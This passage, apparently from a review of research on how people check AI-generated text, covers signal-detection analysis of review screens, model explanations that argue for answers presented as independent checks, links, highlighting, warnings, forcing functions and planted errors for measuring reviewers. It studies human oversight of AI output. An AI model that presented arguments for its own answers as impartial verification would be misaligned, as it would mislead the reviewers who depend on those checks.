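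In signal-detection terms, the three groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The explanations mainly raised the criterion, and the passages lowered it a little.

The best screen therefore depends on how common errors are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the same people checked 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, with the same error rates. With explanations, they would miss about 30 false claims and wrongly flag 18 true ones. With the whole article, they would miss 13 and wrongly flag 87, and with passages, they would miss 10 and wrongly flag 151. The explanation screen would have the highest accuracy, at 95%. But the whole article would be a better choice than explanations if a miss were more than about four times as bad as a false alarm and the reviewers had time to read it.

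### How the researchers made the explanations

The explanations came from GPT-OSS:20B, the same model that wrote the answers. Irons and colleagues gave it the article, the question and the answer, and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not the answer was right. For some wrong answers, it instead explained why they were wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations.

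Participants didn't know about this instruction. The researchers told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Someone who believed this had good reason to follow the explanation, because a second opinion that supports an answer is evidence for it. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a screen presents an argument for an answer as a check of that answer. The written critiques of computer code suggest that an explanation from a model told to look for errors might do much less harm.

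It's also possible that participants made few judgments of their own. If the model defended all the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, a person who always followed it would get almost exactly the results in the table. The d′ of 1.8 would then measure how often the model failed to follow its instructions, which Irons and colleagues say only happened "sometimes" without giving a rate.

Participants who saw explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the article or the passages. But they trusted the AI that had written the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passages group, although the answers were the same. People who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57). But they rated it after the task, so they may have trusted it because they had found little wrong with it.

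### Short answers and long ones

The screen made little difference when the answer was a single fact, such as where a study took place. It mattered more when the answer was a list or summary, such as a list of threats to an animal or a summary of the main finding. For these answers, people given the whole article were significantly more accurate than people given explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people given passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08).

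A reader needs only one sentence to confirm that a study took place in Scotland. An answer that lists threats might draw on five paragraphs, and if the panel shows only three of them, a correct answer can look unsupported. That would explain why the group shown passages rejected more of the longer answers. Irons and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they had not planned this analysis in detail, so it needs repeating.

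Passages are also unlikely to help people notice omissions. Every wrong answer in this experiment said something false, so the experiment didn't test answers that were wrong only because they left something out. If a draft reply discusses stomach viruses but omits diabetic ketoacidosis, a search based on its words would find more about stomach viruses and probably nothing about ketoacidosis. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study by Butcher and colleagues, in which people extracted information faster from retrieved passages than from the full text but missed more of the key details.

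The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, whereas professional reviewers might care more and know where in a document to look. Irons and colleagues also left out articles for which participants had hardly used the panel, so their results apply to people who open the evidence, which many reviewers may not do in practice.

### Explanations in other experiments

Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. They also thought answers with explanations were better, and asked fewer follow-up questions.

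Sources and noticeable inconsistencies in the response both reduced reliance on wrong answers in that experiment. For example, even a reader who knows nothing about rivers has reason to doubt an explanation that gives a river's length as 300 kilometres and then describes it as longer than a 400-kilometre river. Training a model to stop contradicting itself, without making its answers more accurate, would remove that clue.

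In another study that Irons and colleagues cite, Si and colleagues compared language model explanations with web search as aids to fact-checking. The explanations made checking efficient, but people were more likely to accept a false claim when the model argued for it. Showing people the case for and against each claim seems to reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

*AI Knows Best?* compared AI verdicts with and without explanations. The 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They saw the AI's verdict alone, with written reasoning, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both. The AI was right 80% of the time.

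| What participants saw | Tutors who followed a wrong verdict | Lay participants who followed one | Seconds per judgment (tutors, lay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 66% | 76% | 5.9, 6.9 |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75% | 80% | 10.3, 11.9 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 79% | 11.1, 12.6 |
| Verdict and both | 72% | 84% | 11.9, 12.1 |

Reasoning significantly increased the share of wrong verdicts that people followed, but it also made them less likely to reject correct ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not change significantly. Highlighting did not significantly increase the share of wrong verdicts that people followed or change their accuracy.

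The reasoning took people extra time to read here, whereas the explanations in the CSIRO experiment saved time. This is probably because the CSIRO explanations replaced a whole article, while the reasoning was extra text on top of a tutor's short praise. A hospital that wants to save physicians' time would therefore gain little from adding an explanation to every sentence of a short note.

### Links that readers may not open

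In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how links to sources affect trust. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 Americans the answers that Google's AI search feature gave to nine queries on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Some participants saw the answers without links, and others saw the same text with the links.

Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and said how willing they would be to share it with an interested friend. On seven-point scales, links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12.

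These effects are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than it first appears because the main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as if they were independent. When Li and Aral ran a check that reassigned participants to groups at random, the effects were only just significant (p = 0.03 for trust and 0.04 for sharing).

Participants trusted answers with a bad link about as much as answers with good links. In seven of the answers, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one link with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.02 points lower with the bad link, and the 95% confidence interval (about −0.05 to 0.01) rules out all but a tiny drop. Participants may not have noticed the bad link, or they may have noticed it and still believed the text, which would be reasonable because a broken link doesn't make a statement false.

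The inflation answer is more worrying because it was actually wrong. It recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for falling prices, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Anyone who opened the link could have discovered the mistake, yet links significantly raised both trust in the answer and willingness to share it. This is only one answer, but it is the experiment's clearest case of links making a false claim more believable.

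So Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while Li and Aral found that links increased trust even when the links were bad. The two results are compatible if a link helps people who open it and reassures people who don't. The overall effect then depends on how many people open it:

miss rate = o × (miss rate of those who open the link) + (1 − o) × (miss rate of those who don't)

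Suppose readers miss 60% of false claims when there are no links. With links, readers who open them miss 20%, while those who don't are reassured by seeing them and miss 70%. If half of readers open the links, the overall miss rate falls to 45%, but if only a tenth do, it rises to 65%. With these numbers, links reduce the overall miss rate only if more than a fifth of readers open them.

This explanation is plausible, but neither result proves it. Li and Aral counted all clicks, including rating clicks, so they can't tell who opened a source. People shown links made about 0.33 more clicks and spent about six seconds longer per answer. Even if every extra click opened a link, that is only about one link for every three answers. The two experiments also measured different things, since Li and Aral asked about trust in answers that were mostly accurate.

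Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving all readers the same mix of true and false claims with links, and requiring a randomly chosen half to open each link before answering. Comparing readers who chose to open a link with those who didn't would be misleading, because those who opened it may have been more suspicious to begin with.

A screen could avoid the problem by showing the supporting passage beside the claim. A reader could still ignore the passage, but if she compared the two, she could see, for example, that the source has "severe" where the draft has "moderate".

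### Highlighting doubtful statements

Li and Aral also tested colour-coded highlighting, which they added by hand. Green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere on the web, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. On average, highlighted answers scored 0.16 points lower than plain ones for trust and 0.18 points lower for willingness to share.

Judging by the study's figures, orange highlighting seems to have caused nearly all of the drop in trust, although the researchers conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower for trust than answers with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the answers with both colours must have scored about the same as plain text, and the orange-only answers about 0.33 points lower than plain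 text.

Designers may want a warning colour to lower trust. Whether that helps depends on whether readers doubt the orange sentence in particular or the whole answer. Li and Aral asked for one rating of the whole answer, so their results can't show which happened. Readers also spent about five seconds less on highlighted answers than on plain ones, which gives little reason to think they checked the orange parts.

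Highlighting could also lead readers to neglect the unmarked text. If software marks 10 of the 40 claims in a note as doubtful, and those 10 include 70% of the errors, a physician who checks only the marked claims will find at most 70% of the errors. If she spent the same time checking 10 claims chosen at random, she would find at most 25% on average. But if she would otherwise have read all 40 carefully, the highlighting may make her miss errors she would have caught.

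### General warnings and specific ones

Many chatbots display a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." This is very easy to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found that it had the weakest and most mixed evidence of the measures they reviewed. Kıyak and colleagues showed such a warning to medical students who were using ChatGPT to reach a diagnosis, and it did not change how readily they took the chatbot's advice.

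That isn't surprising, because the warning appears beside both right and wrong answers, like the "AI-generated" label on headlines. Readers probably stop noticing it after seeing it many times.

Expressing doubt in the answer itself seems to work better. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's trust in an AI search tool and made their own answers more accurate. Such a phrase can be informative because it need not appear in every answer, provided the model uses it in those that are more likely to be wrong.

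Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In tasks across three domains, these descriptions helped people spot the system's errors and decide when to rely on it.

A description like this helps a reviewer decide which claims to check. Suppose a physician can check 12 of the 40 claims in a note, and finds every error among those she checks. If she picks claims at random, she will find 30% of the errors on average. If she knows that 60% of this scribe's errors are in the ten claims about medicines, and checks those ten and two others at random, she will find about 63%.

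However, the description has to stay accurate. If a software update fixes the errors in the medicines but introduces errors in the family history, she will check the wrong part of the note with more confidence than before. Somebody would have to audit the system after each update and rewrite the description.

Bo and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a language model's advice in an experiment with 400 participants. People answered law-school admission questions and made numerical estimates with the advice, some of which was wrong. It came with a disclaimer, with highlighting, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it. For a multiple-choice question, advice that implied the answer could explain what a valid argument would need and leave the reader to work out that only option C has it.

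One way to make people think is to imply an answer rather than state it, so that they can't just copy it. This also makes good advice harder to use, because a reader who misunderstands the hint will get the question wrong even though the model was right. Bo and colleagues therefore measured "appropriate reliance" (following good advice and rejecting bad) as well as overreliance.

According to Blanchard and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words has changed people's behaviour in experiments, but companies are unlikely to add it to their own chatbots. A company that wants customers to trust its assistant has little reason to mark a third of each answer as uncertain.

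### Pauses, and judging before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts people before they accept an AI's advice. It might delay the advice for several seconds, prompt people to record their own answer first, or prompt them to think of a way the advice could be wrong.

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested features of this kind in an experiment where people made nutrition decisions with help from an AI whose suggestions were sometimes wrong. They recorded how often people disagreed with the AI and how accurate their decisions were.

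Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a physician working alone is right in 75, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she gets 90 right. If she records her own answer first, and then keeps it in half of the cases where the two differ, the results look like this:

| | Cases | Right if she always follows the AI | Right if she keeps her own answer half the time |
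|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Only the AI right | 22.5 | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| Only the physician right | 7.5 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Both wrong | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total right | | 90 | 82.5 |

The physician avoids almost four of the AI's errors but rejects about 11 pieces of good advice. To benefit overall, she would have to be more than three times as likely to keep her answer when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Recording an answer first helps only if disagreeing with the AI makes her look again at the evidence. If she becomes attached to what she wrote, she will do worse. Judging first would be more worthwhile if the AI were less accurate or the physician were more accurate.

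The order in which reviewers see the AI's answer and form their own judgment probably matters. In the research described earlier, physicians deferred more to an AI suggestion, and newsreaders gave more weight to an AI verdict, when they saw it before forming their own view. Neither finding shows that people who judged first made better decisions overall.

A ten-second pause before each of 40 claims would also add nearly seven minutes to the review of a note, more than the four and a half minutes physicians needed to correct a note in the simulation of AI scribes. A single pause before the whole note would be bearable, but a busy physician might spend it answering a message.

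Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is practical when there is one answer, such as a diagnosis or a grade. It is impractical for a clinical note with 40 claims, because listing them all from memory would amount to writing the note. A physician could perhaps list the patient's medicines and the most urgent problem before the software shows its version. That would take less than a minute and might catch some omissions, which reading the draft alone would not reveal.

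A review screen can also show the evidence before the answer. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, built a screen like this for food scientists. The system answers questions from a database of facts about foods, chemicals and diseases, and it lets users look at the facts it has found before it shows the answer based on them.

The researchers had first watched five students use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. The students tended to anchor on the chatbot's answer and to trust the evidence too readily because it looked orderly. Six people with experience in food science then tried the new screen. Some inspected the evidence before seeing the answer and traced mistakes back to the evidence. The study had too few users to show how many more errors such a screen would help people catch. One limit was that users couldn't notice a fact was missing from the evidence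 unless they already knew it.

### The work of correcting an error

A reviewer who flags an error often has to fix it too, which gives her a reason not to flag it. *Bias in the Loop* tested the effect of this extra work. Its 2,784 participants checked whether an AI had picked out the right greenhouse gas emissions figure from each of ten tables in company reports. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it.

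People who had to enter the right figure flagged fewer figures. They missed more errors, as one would expect if they were avoiding work, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but this difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

Accuracy rose even though participants missed more of the wrong figures. Since four of the seven scored figures were wrong, the false-alarm rate must have fallen by several points. This looks more like a change of criterion, with participants less willing to call a figure wrong, than the loss of engagement described in the paper's summary.

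People may be saving effort, or looking for the right figure may itself be a check. Someone who suspects that 533 tonnes is wrong but finds no better number in the table may sensibly withdraw her objection. Either explanation would produce fewer flags of both kinds. Recording how often people started a correction and then abandoned it could help tell the two explanations apart.

The paper recommends having one group mark errors and another correct them. The physician, for example, could press a button that marks a sentence as doubtful and sends it to an assistant along with the recording. She would probably flag more sentences, and the assistant would spend part of the day checking ones that turned out to be true. The arrangement makes sense where missed errors have serious consequences and somebody has time to deal with the false alarms.

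How often participants caught errors depended far more on the kind of error than on the amount of work. They caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. For one table, 79% of participants called the AI's technically correct figure wrong. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, probably because a bonus doesn't help people understand the rules.

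A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had reported their attitude to AI in a survey. Those with a more favourable attitude missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Sceptical participants flagged more figures, including more correct ones. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured participants who flagged more, so the result does not show that sceptics make better reviewers.

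Suppose a sceptic flags 75% of wrong figures and 40% of right ones, and an enthusiast flags 65% and 30%. If four out of seven figures are wrong, the sceptic judges 69% of them correctly and the enthusiast 67%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy falls to 61% and the enthusiast's rises to 70%. An employer who chose sceptics would miss fewer wrong figures, which may be worthwhile, but wouldn't necessarily get people who are better at telling right figures from wrong ones.

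### Planting known errors

Airport security software can insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tell the screener whether she noticed it. This measures how many weapons she misses and makes them seem less rare, which could counteract the low-prevalence effect. A hospital could do the same with AI drafts by changing "severe" to "moderate" in a few notes a week and recording whether the physician objects.

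Planting errors in AI output already works as a way to measure how often people miss errors. Irons and colleagues used this method, as did the experiments on AI ratings of teaching videos and on bugs in computer code.

It would take around 90 planted errors to estimate one reviewer's catch rate to within ten percentage points either way, so a hospital could get a useful figure for a whole department sooner than for one physician.

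Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and 20 are still in the notes. This assumes planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. If the real ones are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 40% of them, there were 75, and 45 remain. Planted errors should therefore imitate the mistakes the system makes, including omissions.

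Planted errors might help keep reviewers of AI text attentive. *Bias in the Loop* proposes scattering them through a task to see whether reviewers notice, and adjusting the task accordingly, but leaves this to future research. In a related test, it found that whether the AI's first three figures were all wrong or all right made no meaningful difference to how many errors participants caught in the next seven figures.

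That result is mildly discouraging, but it doesn't fairly test the airport method. Nobody told participants that the first three figures were wrong, so those who missed the errors had no reason to become more careful. More than half of the later figures were also wrong, so errors were never rare. In the visual-search research, bursts of common targets with feedback reduced misses, but false alarms rose too.

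A better test would use long documents in which about 1% of claims are false. Some reviewers would work as usual. Others would get enough planted errors to raise the share of false claims to 5%, and half of these reviewers would learn immediately which planted errors they had missed. The researchers would compare how many of the original errors each group caught and how many true claims it flagged. If planted errors only lower reviewers' criterion for flagging a claim, both numbers should rise. If they keep reviewers' minds from wandering, sensitivity, the ability to tell false claims from true ones, should improve.

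A weapon planted in a screening image can't get onto the plane, but an error planted in a clinical note will stay there if the physician signs without noticing it, so the software has to remove it. That is simple if she hasn't changed the sentence. If she has rewritten it but kept the wrong word, the software may fail to detect the error, and the hospital itself will have put a false claim into the patient's record.
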